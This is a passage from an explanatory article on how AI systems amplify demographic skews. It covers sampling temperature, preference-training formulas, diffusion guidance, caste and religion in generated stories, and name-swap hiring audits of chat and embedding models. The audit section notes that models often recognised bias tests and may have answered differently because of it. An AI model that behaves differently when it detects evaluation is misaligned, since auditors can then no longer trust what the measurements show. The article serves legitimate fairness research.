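At a temperature of 0.5, each probability is squared, so 0.7 and 0.3 become 0.49 and 0.09, or about 84% and 16% after rescaling. Developers lower the temperature to make text more predictable. Greedy decoding is the extreme case, in which the program always takes the most probable word.

| Setting | "his" | "her" |
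|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 (faithful sampling) | 70% | 30% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 77% | 23% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 84% | 16% |
| Temperature 0.2 | 98.6% | 1.4% |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% |

Greedy decoding always picks the most likely option, however small its lead. It turns even a 51/49 split into 100/0, whereas sampling at a temperature of 0.5 changes the split only to 52/48. The most likely option doesn't need a majority either. If the most common of several hundred surnames has a probability of 3%, every character gets that surname. A classifier that labels every blurred image of a cook as a woman amplifies a skew in the same way, because it reports only the most likely label.

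Image generators show the same contrast between faithful sampling and a setting that favours typical outputs. In *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*, Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues trained face generators on three sets of 12,000 photographs, in which 20%, 50% or 80% of the people appeared Black and the rest white. The generated faces matched the racial mix of each training set to within sampling error. They then applied truncation, which keeps a generator's random inputs close to their average and gives cleaner but less varied pictures. With a generator trained on a widely used collection of faces, 4% of them Black and 69% white, strong truncation cut the Black share of the output from 4% to 0%. With the generator trained on 80% Black faces, it raised the Black share. Human raters judged the truncated faces to be better in quality, which helps explain why developers use truncation.

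### Rewarding the answers that people prefer

Commercial language models go through post-training, which follows the initial learning from bulk text and shapes how the model behaves. In one common form, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences as a numerical reward r, and training raises the average reward. A penalty keeps the new probabilities, π, close to the original ones, π_ref. Training looks for the π that maximises

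J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π_ref(y)],

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The second sum, called the KL divergence, is zero when π equals π_ref and grows as the two move apart.

At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another cannot change J. This requires r(y) − β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] to have the same value for every answer. Solving for π gives

π(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

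where Z rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Dividing the formula for answer a by the formula for answer b removes Z:

π(a)/π(b) = [π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)] × exp([r(a) − r(b)]/β).

If stories about male engineers earn a reward β higher than stories about female engineers, training multiplies their odds by e, or about 2.72. The odds rise from 2.33 to 6.34, and the 70/30 split becomes about 86/14. A difference of 2β gives 95/5, and 3β gives 98/2. Preference training can also overturn a majority, since a difference of β in favour of stories about women would reduce the men's share to 46%. That is one possible reason why the language models that Zheng and colleagues tested generated mostly women when inventing chief executives.

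GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that this objective causes much of the loss of variety in post-trained models, whichever training algorithm is used. The optimum depends exponentially on reward divided by β, so a small difference in reward has a very large effect when β is small. With β at 0.001, their example value, a reward gap of 0.01 multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-reward answer by about 22,000. A lower-reward answer that started at 30% would then appear about once in 51,000 outputs. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum never reduces an answer's probability to exactly zero, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. The proof is correct, but a group that appears once in 51,000 outputs is absent for practical purposes.

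When two answers earn the same reward, their ratio stays the same for any value of β, so a 70/30 split remains 70/30. To become equally likely, the rarer answer needs an extra reward of β log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85β. GX-Chen and colleagues apply this principle by raising the reward of good answers that had a low probability under the original model. This increased variety without lowering quality in their tests on language models and on a model that designs molecules.

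In practice, training can concentrate outputs more than the formula implies. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) examined post-training on problems whose solutions a program can mark as right or wrong. All correct solutions earned the same reward, so the optimum would keep their relative proportions unchanged. Yet training substantially reduced the variety of solutions in open-weight models of three sizes, on tasks ranging from code to planning.

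### What raters reward

Preference training amplifies a majority only if answers that fit the majority pattern score higher, which could happen if raters prefer familiar text. *Verbalized Sampling*, a paper on why language models repeat themselves, reports that people who compare answers systematically favour familiar text, and confirms this in datasets of human preferences. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) reports that raters tend to prefer the answer to which an untuned model assigns a higher probability, even when both answers are equally correct.

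Suppose this taste adds α log π_ref(y) to the reward of each answer. For answers that are otherwise equally good, the optimum becomes

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β).

If α equals β, the exponent is 2 and the 70/30 split becomes 84/16, the same result as a temperature of 0.5. But training has built this shift into the model, so sampling at temperature 1 no longer recovers the original proportions. It is less certain how strongly this applies to how models portray people, because the evidence concerns the familiarity of text in general, and raters may not find a story about a female engineer unfamiliar.

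A slim majority among the raters can have a similar effect. In the usual reward model, the difference in reward between two answers is the log of the odds that raters prefer one to the other. If 55% prefer the first answer, its reward is higher by log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. With β at 0.1, this difference multiplies the model's odds of giving the first answer over the second by about 7.4, which turns a 70/30 split into about 95/5.

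Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained copies of three language models towards one side of cultural disagreements, such as individualism against collectivism. When trained on example answers, the models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions, including those on topics left out of the training. With more training, they increasingly chose it even when the prompt told them to take the other side. Users may therefore find it harder to get the other side by asking for it. In the main runs, every training example favored the same side, so the experiment shows the effect of a much stronger signal than a 55% majority would give.

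### Defaults in current models

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) measured how far current models concentrate on a few answers. It asked 105 models for one-word answers to 96 prompts, such as naming a tree, a tool or a vegetable, and put each prompt to each model eight times. Oak made up 95% of the models' answers for trees, whereas 31% of people in an older survey named it first. Across the 20 categories shared with that survey, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' replies and 36% of people's first responses. The study requested a temperature of 1, so greedy decoding does not explain the result.

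The answer models gave most often was also the most common in ordinary text in only 14 of the 96 categories. "Potato" is a more frequent word than "carrot", yet models named potato in only 4 of 828 answers for a vegetable and carrot in 92%. If models had chosen among the same answers in proportion to word frequency, the leading answer would have had an average share of 12% instead of 63%. These figures rule out a simple link between how often a word occurs and how often models choose it, but not a majority pattern in the sense used here, which depends on context. The relevant count would be how often each word appears as an example of a vegetable, but Parikh used general word frequencies.

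He also traced which training stages produce the concentration, using models whose developers have published a copy after each stage. In one of them, OLMo 3.1 32B, the share of answers that matched the 105 models' favourite was 23% after the initial training. It rose to 54% after supervised fine-tuning, which is training on example answers, and to 58% after preference training. Part of the rise comes from the model learning to answer questions. But the initial model already ranked the favourite first among the leading candidates in 68% of categories. Fine-tuning left that figure unchanged while raising the favourite's share of the candidates' probability from 44% to 58%. In this model, fine-tuning strengthened an existing lead and preference training added little, so the preference formula describes a possible effect but does not fully explain the concentration he observed.

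Fine-tuning does not always narrow a model's output. Skobelev and colleagues measured the chance that two independent model answers to a question match, and divided it by the same chance for human answers. If people split 70/30, a model that always gave the majority answer would score 1.72, and one that kept the split would score 1. On survey questions, three of their four models began with typical scores between 1.6 and 2.9. After enough training on real people's responses, all four came close to 1. On programming tasks, some models started out more varied than people, and fine-tuning reduced their variety towards the human level. So a model can learn realistic proportions if the examples contain them. Skobelev and colleagues accept that this does not answer the argument about rewards, because more preference data will not change what the preference objective favours.

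### Guidance in image generators

Most image generators that work from text are diffusion models. They start from random noise and remove it in steps, with a neural network estimating the correction at each step. Guidance is a setting that makes each image match its prompt more strongly. At every step, the network makes one estimate with the prompt and one with an empty prompt, and the program exaggerates the difference between them:

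guided estimate = empty-prompt estimate + w × (prompt estimate − empty-prompt estimate).

With w = 1, the program uses the prompt estimate unchanged. Larger values of w give images that fit the prompt better but vary less. The aim is to draw images from a distribution proportional to p(x) p(prompt | x)^w, where p(x) is the probability of image x with no prompt and p(prompt | x) measures how well the image fits the prompt.

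A two-outcome approximation shows why this affects who appears. Suppose that every image is simply "man" or "woman", and ignore all other differences. Bayes' rule then gives

odds with guidance = (odds with the empty prompt)^(1 − w) × (odds with the prompt)^w.

If the empty prompt gives men and women equally often, the first factor is 1. A prompt for an engineer that gives 70% men without guidance then gives 84% at w = 2 and 97% at w = 4. These percentages are approximate, because pictures of men fit the prompt to varying degrees and the step-by-step process does not reach the intended distribution exactly.

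Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, separate this effect from the skew that the model has already learned:

total bias = (share with guidance − share at a reference setting) + (share at the reference setting − target share).

Guidance bias is the difference between the model's output with and without guidance, and model bias is the difference between its unguided output and the target. If the target is 50% men and the model produces 70% without guidance and 97% with it, the total bias is 47 percentage points, of which 20 are model bias and 27 are guidance bias.

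One test measured the contribution of guidance in two recent image generators, Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3) and FLUX.2. It combined 25 occupations with four prompt wordings, 100 pairs in all, and compared the share of women in the images at a low and a high guidance setting. "Majority" here means the sex that makes up most of an occupation's US workforce.

| Effect of stronger guidance | SD3 | FLUX.2 |
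|---|---|---|
| Mostly male jobs: pairs in which men's share rose | 75.0% | 96.2% |
| Mostly female jobs: pairs in which women's share rose | 70.8% | 39.6% |
| Average rise for men in those pairs | 8.4 points | 18.2 points |
| Average rise for women in those pairs | 5.2 points | 13.1 points |

Kim and colleagues trace the difference between the sexes to the empty prompt, which produces more women than men. Guidance pushes away from the empty prompt's output, and so towards men. In the two-outcome approximation, if the empty prompt gives 60% women and w is 4, guidance raises the share of men in a job from 70% to 99%, but raises the share of women in a job from 70% to only 90%. It lowers a 55% share of women to 40%, reversing the majority. The measurements fit this account, since guidance left the share of women unchanged where it was about 61% on SD3 and 63% on FLUX.2, and lowered it where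 women were less common than that.

To test the explanation, the researchers shifted the empty prompt's numerical encoding towards "male". The balance points moved to 52% and 50%, close to an even split. The difference in amplification between the two sides of the balance point shrank from 3.8 points to 0.3 on SD3, and from 8.2 to 4.7 on FLUX.2. The empty prompt therefore accounts for nearly all of the asymmetry in SD3 and under half of it in FLUX.2.

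A version of the correction that adjusts the empty prompt separately for each occupation made the output less sensitive to guidance. Across five guidance settings and 33 occupations, the share of women in FLUX.2's images had varied by 15.9 points on average, and the correction reduced this to 8.4 with little change in image quality. But most of the imbalance was in the model before guidance acted on it. Even with the correction, the largest departure from an even split, averaged over the occupations, was 36.0 points (equivalent to 86% of one sex), down from 44.3.

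A correction made at one guidance setting may not hold at another. Kim and colleagues tested an older Stable Diffusion model that had been retrained with an earlier method to balance the sexes at its default setting. When they varied the guidance, the model's share of women changed by 19.3 percentage points on average.

Other choices in the generating process also affect how much bias appears in the output. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026), in *How I Met Your Bias*, kept trained models fixed and changed only the sampler, the procedure that removes the noise. They varied the strength of guidance, the number and type of steps, and how much fresh noise the program adds between steps. They tested small models trained on deliberately skewed sets of digits and faces, as well as Stable Diffusion. The same model produced more or less of the skewed association depending on the settings. They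 attribute this to fresh noise, which pushes an image off its most direct path and gives rarer results a better chance. A published figure for a generator's bias therefore describes the model together with its settings, and a user who changes the settings may get a different mix of people.

### Caste and religion in GPT-4 Turbo

Most of this work counts men and women. Seth, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, examined caste and religion in stories by GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. They asked for stories about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states (Uttar Pradesh, Tamil Nadu, Odisha and Rajasthan). One set of prompts asked for the main characters' caste, and the other let the model bring in religion through the ritual. For each combination of state, event and prompt set, they generated 100 stories from a plain prompt, 100 by showing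 the model its earlier stories and asking for "another", and 100 by asking for "a different" one. They coded all 7,200 stories by hand and compared the results with Indian census data.

Indian law recognises three broad categories of disadvantaged castes and tribes, which together make up nearly two-thirds of the population. Everyone else belongs to the "General" castes. With the plain prompt, birth stories overrepresented the General castes by 34 percentage points in Odisha and 54 in Uttar Pradesh. For death stories, the excess ranged from 23 points in Tamil Nadu to 57 in Uttar Pradesh. Hindus, who are the majority in all four states, were overrepresented in every state and for every ritual.

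Requests for variety had uneven effects. In Rajasthan and Odisha, asking for "another" birth story pushed the General castes below their share of the population. In Uttar Pradesh, they were still overrepresented in birth stories by 43 percentage points after a request for variety. The requests barely changed the dominance of Hindus, except in Odisha, where more tribal rituals appeared. Many of those stories called the characters "tribal" without naming a tribe, and 18.2% of the Odisha stories contained a caste name that the researchers could not find anywhere.

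Seth and colleagues conclude that the model has a "winner-take-all" tendency, in which a pattern that is even slightly more common in the training data dominates the output. They note that Muslims are 14% of India's population and are widely written about online, so missing data alone is unlikely to explain their near-absence from the stories. If the tendency is real, adding more varied data may not be enough to correct it.

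The stories clearly overrepresent dominant groups, but the evidence that the model amplifies overrepresentation in its training data is weaker. OpenAI has not disclosed that data, so the study had to compare the stories with the census instead. The General castes are a minority of Indians but may well be a majority in English-language writing about Indian rituals, in which case the model may only be reproducing its data. The religion result is stronger evidence of amplification, but the study also has no count of how often each religion appears in the training text.

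The paper attributes the pattern to the model's tendency to favor likely outputs. But the study used the default temperature of 1, which does not sharpen the model's probabilities, so any amplification must already have been present in them, perhaps from post-training. The stories also did not always follow the majority pattern. Marriages between caste groups are rare in India, but the stories featured them far more often than they occur, at rates close to what would result from choosing the bride's and groom's castes separately.

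### Training captions and test prompts

The strongest objection to many reports of amplification comes from a study that had access to the training data. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2024) compared two early versions of Stable Diffusion with LAION, the public collection of captioned images they were trained on. For each of 62 occupations, they took 500 training images whose captions mentioned the job. They then generated 500 images from each of four short prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and used a program to classify the sex of the person shown.

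Bias amplification in version 1.4 averaged 12.57 points across occupations and prompts. This apparently considerable exaggeration of the data was measured using prompts that differed from the captions. On average, 59.5% of the captions stated the person's sex, while the prompts never did. Captions were also more likely to state it when it was unusual for the job. For mechanics, 68% of pictures of women had captions that stated the person's sex, compared with 30% of pictures of men.

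This difference alone can create apparent amplification. Suppose 100 training images of mechanics show 20 women and 80 men. At those rates, about 6 of the women and 56 of the men have captions that do not mention sex. A model that has learned these proportions perfectly will show women in about 10% of its images for the prompt "mechanic". That looks like 10 percentage points of amplification compared with the 20% in the full set, but the model has only reproduced the part of the data that resembles the prompt.

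Seshadri and colleagues narrowed the comparison step by step.

| Comparison, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Average amplification |
|---|---|
| All captions that mention the job | 12.57 points |
| Only captions that do not state the sex | 8.66 |
| Only the captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 |
| Both restrictions together | 4.35 |
| Training captions used as the prompts | 0.68 |
| The same, for captions that do not state the sex | 2.05 |

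Choosing similar captions also dealt with words with several meanings. Training captions containing "president" often referred to the head of a company or club, while the bare prompt mostly produced images of heads of state, most of them American.

Matching the texts removed about two-thirds of the apparent amplification for short prompts. The remaining 4.35 points varied by prompt, with 1.11 for "A photo of the face of" and 8.72 for "A portrait photo of". The remainder was statistically distinguishable from zero for two of the four prompts, as were both small figures for identical texts. Wording also changed the results within a single job, with women making up 9.4% of attorneys in a "portrait photo" and 65.1% of attorneys "at work". The study excluded occupations in which the majority sex switched between the training images and the generated ones, so its averages do not cover reversals.

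The objection does not apply in the same way to the guidance experiments, because Kim and colleagues ran the same prompts through one model at different settings. A mismatch with the training captions therefore cannot explain the shift. Their figures show that stronger guidance widens a skew, but not how the result compares with the training data. The two findings are compatible. A long caption often settles the person's sex, and when it stated the sex, the generated image matched in 98.41% of cases. That leaves guidance little to change, whereas a short prompt leaves the choice open.

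The pictures for the prompt "mechanic" are equally lopsided under either explanation, but the remedies differ. If the captions are responsible, adding more pictures of women labelled "female mechanic" will do little for the prompt "mechanic" alone. Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting captions to look more like the prompts people use. If guidance is responsible, new captions will not be enough, because guidance will still enlarge whatever majority remains.

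## Hiring tests that change only the applicant's name

A model that invents mostly male engineers may still judge a real woman's application fairly, so hiring needs separate tests. The most common is the name-swap audit, which gives a model applications that differ only in the applicant's name. If the model recommends interviewing Emily but not Lakisha, and both have the same degree and work history, the name made the difference. These audits help test the third claim, that a skew affects decisions about jobs, although the applicants are usually fictitious and no employer acts on the answers. They are much weaker evidence about where a skew comes from.

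### Field experiments on human employers

Social scientists and government agencies have used matched applications to study discrimination for at least fifty years, according to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues). In the best-known experiment, published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that about 6.5% of the résumés with distinctively Black names got a callback, and that the rate was 3.2 percentage points higher for distinctively white names. That is an impact ratio of about 0.67, well below the 0.8 threshold of the 80% rule.

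A larger experiment by Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters, published in 2022, sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reports that distinctively Black names lowered the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points. Gao and colleagues cite a figure of 1.6 points, which compares applications to the same employer for the same kind of job. Either figure can serve as a rough human baseline, but a model with a 2.1-point gap would look equal to people under the first and worse than them under the second.

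### Only split pairs count

When a model judges two applicants who differ only in name, it can accept both, reject both, or accept one. If it accepts both, each group gains one callback, and if it rejects both, neither does. The gap between the groups stays the same either way. Let b be the number of pairs in which only the white-named applicant gets a yes, c the number in which only the Black-named applicant does, and N the number of all pairs. Then

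callback gap = 100 × (b − c) / N.

Gao and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, on 24,024 such pairs. It gave both applicants the same answer in 22,628 of them. In the other 1,396, it accepted only the white-named applicant 953 times and only the Black-named one 443 times. The acceptance rate was therefore 2.12 percentage points higher for white-named applicants (510 of 24,024).

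The gap among the split pairs is also unlikely to be luck. If names had no systematic effect, each split pair would be like a coin toss, and about 698 would favour each side, give or take 19. The actual count of 953 exceeds 698 by more than 13 times that margin. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired decisions, uses the statistic (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c), which is about 186 here. Any value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level.

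### Ranking résumés by similarity

One of the most cited results comes from a different kind of system. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three embedding models. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar content get similar lists. A program can then rank résumés by how close each one is to the job description, usually by cosine similarity:

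similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

where a and b are the two lists. The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge.

According to the researchers' own summary for the Brookings Institution, *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (2025), they put 80 different first names, all with the surname Williams, on 554 résumés and compared these with 571 job descriptions in nine occupations. For each description, they selected the most similar 10% of résumés and tested whether any group appeared among them more often than chance would explain. They tested three models in each occupation, for a total of 27 tests for race and 27 for gender.

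White-associated names did significantly better in 85.1% of the race tests and Black-associated names in 8.6%. Men's names did better in 51.9% of the gender tests and women's in 11.1%. Black men fared worst, and their names did not do better than white men's in any test. These percentages count tests and do not measure the size of the gaps, which could be large, or small but detectable because the sample was big.

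An embedding model turns a résumé's text, including the name, into a list of numbers, so changing the name shifts those numbers slightly. Even a small shift can change which résumés are selected. If the top tenth starts at a similarity of 0.810, a résumé that scores 0.812 under one name and 0.809 under another makes the top tenth only under the first. A chat model instead receives an instruction and writes an answer, and post-training may have taught it how to answer questions about job applicants. A result for one kind of system therefore doesn't carry over to the other, even when both were built from the same language model.

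To mirror the US population, Wilson and Caliskan chose white names that appeared about 5.5 times as often in a large collection of text as the Black men's names. The race result therefore mixes the effect of race with the effect of how common a name is. But rarity alone cannot explain why the Black men's names came out ahead of the Black women's names in only 14.8% of the tests between the two, because both sets of names were about equally rare.

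### Fourteen chat models

Gao and colleagues ran the largest of these audits on chat models, following the design of the 2022 field experiment. They took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs at large US companies and created four pairs of applicants for each. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender. The prompt told the model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview. Each request showed one applicant. The temperature was 0, so the model gave its most probable answer. Eight developers released the 14 models between May 2023 and April 2026.

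| Result for race | Models (gap in percentage points; plus favours white names) |
|---|---|
| White names favoured | GPT-3.5-turbo (+2.12) |
| No detectable gap | Claude 3 Haiku, Llama-3.3-70B (−0.16), GPT-oss-120b, GPT-5.4-mini (−0.14) |
| Black names favoured, but not after correction for testing 14 models | Gemini-2.5-flash (−0.37), Grok-4.1-fast (−0.40) |
| Black names favoured | GPT-4o-mini (−0.61), Gemma-4-31B (−0.67), Claude Haiku 4.5 (−0.70), DeepSeek-V3.1 (−1.04), Qwen3.5-397B (−1.04), GLM-5.1 (−1.60), Llama-3.1-8B (−3.01) |

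The results for gender look similar, based on 48,048 pairs for each of 13 models. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points. Ten of the other twelve models favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and Gemini-2.5-flash and GPT-5.4-mini showed no gap.

Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal across generations of models, but the earlier generation consists of one model. The later models' results are consistent enough to rule out the simple view that language models reproduce employers' preference for white names. The race and gender gaps do not always occur together, as they should if a single change in training had caused both. Claude 3 Haiku had the largest gap in favour of women, 5.80 points, and no detectable gap for race.

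The size of a gap can also understate how often the name affects a decision. Changing the name altered Llama-3.1-8B's decision in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total. The model's gap of 3.01 points implies that about 2,180 of these pairs favoured the Black-named applicant and 1,460 the white-named one, so most of the changes cancelled out. If they had cancelled out completely, the audit would have reported no gap, even though the name still changed many individual decisions.

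### A penalty for Black men

Scores can show patterns that yes-or-no totals for race or gender hide. *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2024) had models score invented résumés with randomly assigned work experience, education and skills. Their summary of the published study, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025), reports that five models scored about 361,000 résumés from 0 to 100. All five gave women higher scores than men, and most gave Black men lower scores than white men.

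| Group | Difference in score | Change in chance of advancing |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | +0.379 | +1.7 points |
| White women | +0.223 | +1.4 points |
| Black men | −0.303 | −1.4 points |

The last column assumes that the employer advances everyone who scores at least 80, which about 35% of applicants do. Many applicants score close to that cutoff, so a difference of a fraction of a point can change how many advance. If white men advance at 35%, Black men advance at 33.6% and Black women at 36.7%. The impact ratio of Black men to Black women is then 0.92, which would pass the 80% rule even though the names alone caused the difference.

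An audit of race alone would almost miss this. With equal numbers of men and women, Black applicants average 0.04 points above white men and white applicants average 0.11 above, a difference of only 0.07. The bonus for Black women nearly cancels the penalty for Black men. Gao and colleagues report a single race gap for each model, so their results could include a similar cancellation.

### Real applications and forced choices

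Through a public records request, Gaebler and colleagues obtained the résumés and recorded interviews of 801 applicants for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. They made eight versions of each file, changing names, pronouns and other clues to represent every combination of four racial groups and two genders. Eight models then rated each version from 1 to 5. Women scored somewhat higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants generally scored higher than white ones, though less so with the two Mistral models.

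In further tests with GPT-3.5, the pattern remained when the researchers reworded the prompt, told the model to follow anti-discrimination guidelines, or removed the interviews. It also remained when they replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly white one in West Virginia to check whether the model was matching teachers to pupils by race.

In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) gave 22 models a job description with two CVs, one under a man's name and one under a woman's, and asked them to choose the better-qualified candidate rather than rate each one. Each pair appeared twice with the names swapped, so that differences in CV quality could not favour either sex. Across 70 occupations and 30,690 valid answers, the models chose the woman 56.9% of the time, and every model chose the woman more often than the man. The preference disappeared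 when he replaced the names with neutral labels and assigned each label equally often to men and women.

It also nearly disappeared when the same models rated the CVs one at a time. Women's average rating was negligibly higher, and no single model showed a significant difference. A rating from 1 to 10 can hide a slight preference, since two CVs that both get an 8 look equal. When the model has to pick one of them, that preference decides which. Which result is relevant depends on how an employer uses the model. A firm that interviews everyone rated 8 or above would see little effect, but one that asks for the better of two finalists could see a large one.

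### Opposite results from the same model

Differences between models explain only part of the disagreement between audits. GPT-3.5 favoured men and white applicants in the test by Gao and colleagues, but women in the test by An and colleagues and minority applicants in the Texas study. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* cites two further résumé audits of the same version of GPT-3.5, one of which found extensive racial and gender bias while the other found none. These contradictions considerably weaken the evidence for a reversal across model generations, because that comparison starts with GPT-3.5. On a different task, GPT-3.5 might already have favoured women or Black applicants.

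Which gender a model favours can depend on the task. Keita and colleagues asked five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in versions for men and women. Every model gave the men's versions higher estimates, by 1% to 3% on average. The versions also differed in wording, for example describing men as "decisive" and women as "empathetic". A follow-up with four of the models on 300 résumés separated the effect of the applicant's stated gender from that of the wording. When the wording was the same and the model played an ordinary recruiter, a man's name, title and pronouns alone raised the estimate by $911 to $1,208 in three models and had no significant effect in the fourth. One of those three was a DeepSeek model, while a different DeepSeek model favoured women by 2.12 points in Gao and colleagues' study of interview decisions. A company that used models of this kind for both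 tasks could invite more women to interview but offer them lower salaries.

The order of the candidates often matters more than their names. In Rozado's experiment, the models picked whoever came first 63.5% of the time, about twice as far from an even split as their preference for women. *Fragile preferences*, a study of order effects in three models, found a stronger effect in GPT-4o-mini, which chose women 54.8% of the time but chose the candidate in its favoured position in 92.8% of comparisons between a man and a woman. The favoured position is not always the first. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four newer models on pairs in which one résumé was clearly stronger, and all four picked the stronger résumé more often when it came second. Two of them, Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, picked it less than half the time when it came first.

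Rozado's audit showed each pair of applications in both orders, which removes the effect of order from the average, but the effect remains when an employer enters each pair only once. If the employer lists applicants alphabetically or by who applied first, the order may also be related to their backgrounds.

Tied rankings are hard to interpret. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) asked five current models to rank four applicants and allowed ties. When the four had the same résumé under names that suggested four different races, the models ranked them equal every time. They also tied every set of résumés that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. Asked afterwards what such a request was for, the models called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. The models might have tied the applicants because the résumés were otherwise identical, because they recognised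 a test, or because they had no racial preference, and this experiment cannot separate these explanations.

Vohra and Ravikiran also disguised the test by building sets of résumés that varied in quality, with each race appearing equally often at every quality level. Only 2% of the models' responses identified these as bias tests without being asked. The rankings still showed no detectable difference by race. The whole study made 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and emergency care, and none of its 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. For shortlisting, the gap between Black and white names was 0.2 points, and the data are consistent with a gap of at most half a point in either direction. In the disguised rankings, being listed first improved a résumé's rank by 0.11 places, an effect at least as large as any effect of the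 name.

This null result is more persuasive than most because the researchers tested whether their method could detect disparities. They planted artificial ones in the emergency-care rankings and reliably recovered the larger ones, but not the smallest. The result is limited because the study used 12 basic profiles for each domain and averaged over five models. One of the five, Qwen3.5-397B, had favoured Black names by about a point in the larger audit by Gao and colleagues, and averaging can hide a gap of that size in a single model.

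They also caught an error of their own. When they reworded the instructions, Black applicants' scores seemed to fall by 0.32 points relative to white applicants'. They had accidentally assigned the two groups different applications in that part of the test, and the effect shrank to 0.01 points when they compared scores on the same applications.

A name is only one cue to an applicant's identity, and it also hints at class, age and citizenship. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) summarises an experiment by Tonneau and colleagues with 14.8 million prompts, in which different cues for the same group had only partly overlapping effects on the models' answers, and the size and sometimes the direction of the measured bias depended on the cue. A model that treats "Lakisha" and "Emily" alike may still treat Black and white applicants differently when the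 cue is a dialect or membership of a professional society.

### Does the gap come from the training data?

None of these audits counts how often each group appears in a model's training data, so they cannot establish the first of the four claims, that some groups are scarce in that data. They do test a prediction people often draw from that claim, that scarce or unfavourable text about Black applicants and women leads directly to fewer interviews for them. If that were true, models should favour white men. Most recent chat models do not, and several disfavour them.

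The usual explanation is post-training. Gao and colleagues argue that developers first trained models away from the white and male patterns in bulk text, overshot, and then moved towards neutrality. In the published version of their study, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), Gaebler and colleagues say the cause is unclear but suggest that post-training intended to correct bias may be responsible. An and colleagues consider both the training text and overcompensation during later training as possible causes, and Rozado leaves the question open. The post-training explanation is plausible because the formula for preference training shows that a small difference in reward can reverse a majority.

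But all these audits tested finished models, so they cannot isolate the cause. Between 2023 and 2026 developers also changed the bulk data, its filtering and the size of the models, any of which could have contributed. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, from July 2024, had the largest gap in favour of Black names, while the larger Llama-3.3-70B, released four months later, had none. A general shift in how companies train models would not by itself explain that difference.

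A better test would give the same pairs of applications to copies of one model saved after each stage of training, as Parikh did for one-word answers. If the model favoured white names before post-training but not afterwards, post-training would be the likely cause of the change. The test still would not show whether the earlier preference came from scarce data or unfavourable data. Bulk text contains few descriptions of Black engineers and many accounts of employers who passed them over, and either might teach a model to prefer white names.

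### Résumé content and the better candidate

A name-swap audit changes only the applicant's name, so it cannot detect a penalty on anything else in the application. Amazon's recruiting tool marked down résumés that contained the word "women's" and graduates of two women's colleges. If an auditor had changed only the first name on each of those résumés, the penalty would have lowered both versions' scores equally, and the audit would have found no gap.

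Removing names does not solve this either. When Gaebler and colleagues deleted names and pronouns from the Texas applications, the differences in selection rates between groups hardly changed, and models could still accurately infer applicants' race and gender from the remaining text. These differences do not prove bias, because the real applicants may have differed in qualifications. Distinguishing bias from differences in qualifications requires a measure of who was better qualified, which a name-swap audit does not include.

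The audit also doesn't measure whether a screener can identify qualified candidates. A program that accepts everyone has a callback gap of zero, and one that chooses at random has a gap of zero on average. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested competence and fairness together in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*. They used real job advertisements to generate pairs of résumés in which one candidate had all of the other's relevant qualifications plus one, two or three more. A sound screener should always pick the more qualified candidate. They also generated pairs with equal qualifications but different demographic signals, where the screener should pick neither.

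When the better candidate had three extra qualifications, most of the nine models chose correctly more than 95% of the time. With only one extra, accuracy ranged from 87% to 93% for Claude Sonnet 4, the best model, and from 44% to 50% for Llama 3.3 70B, depending on which program had written the résumés. Most errors were refusals to choose, which a recruiter could review. On a small sample of real résumés from an online forum, accuracy averaged 9 percentage points lower. Close calls are probably common for popular jobs, so these errors could affect more applicants than a gap of one or two points between names.

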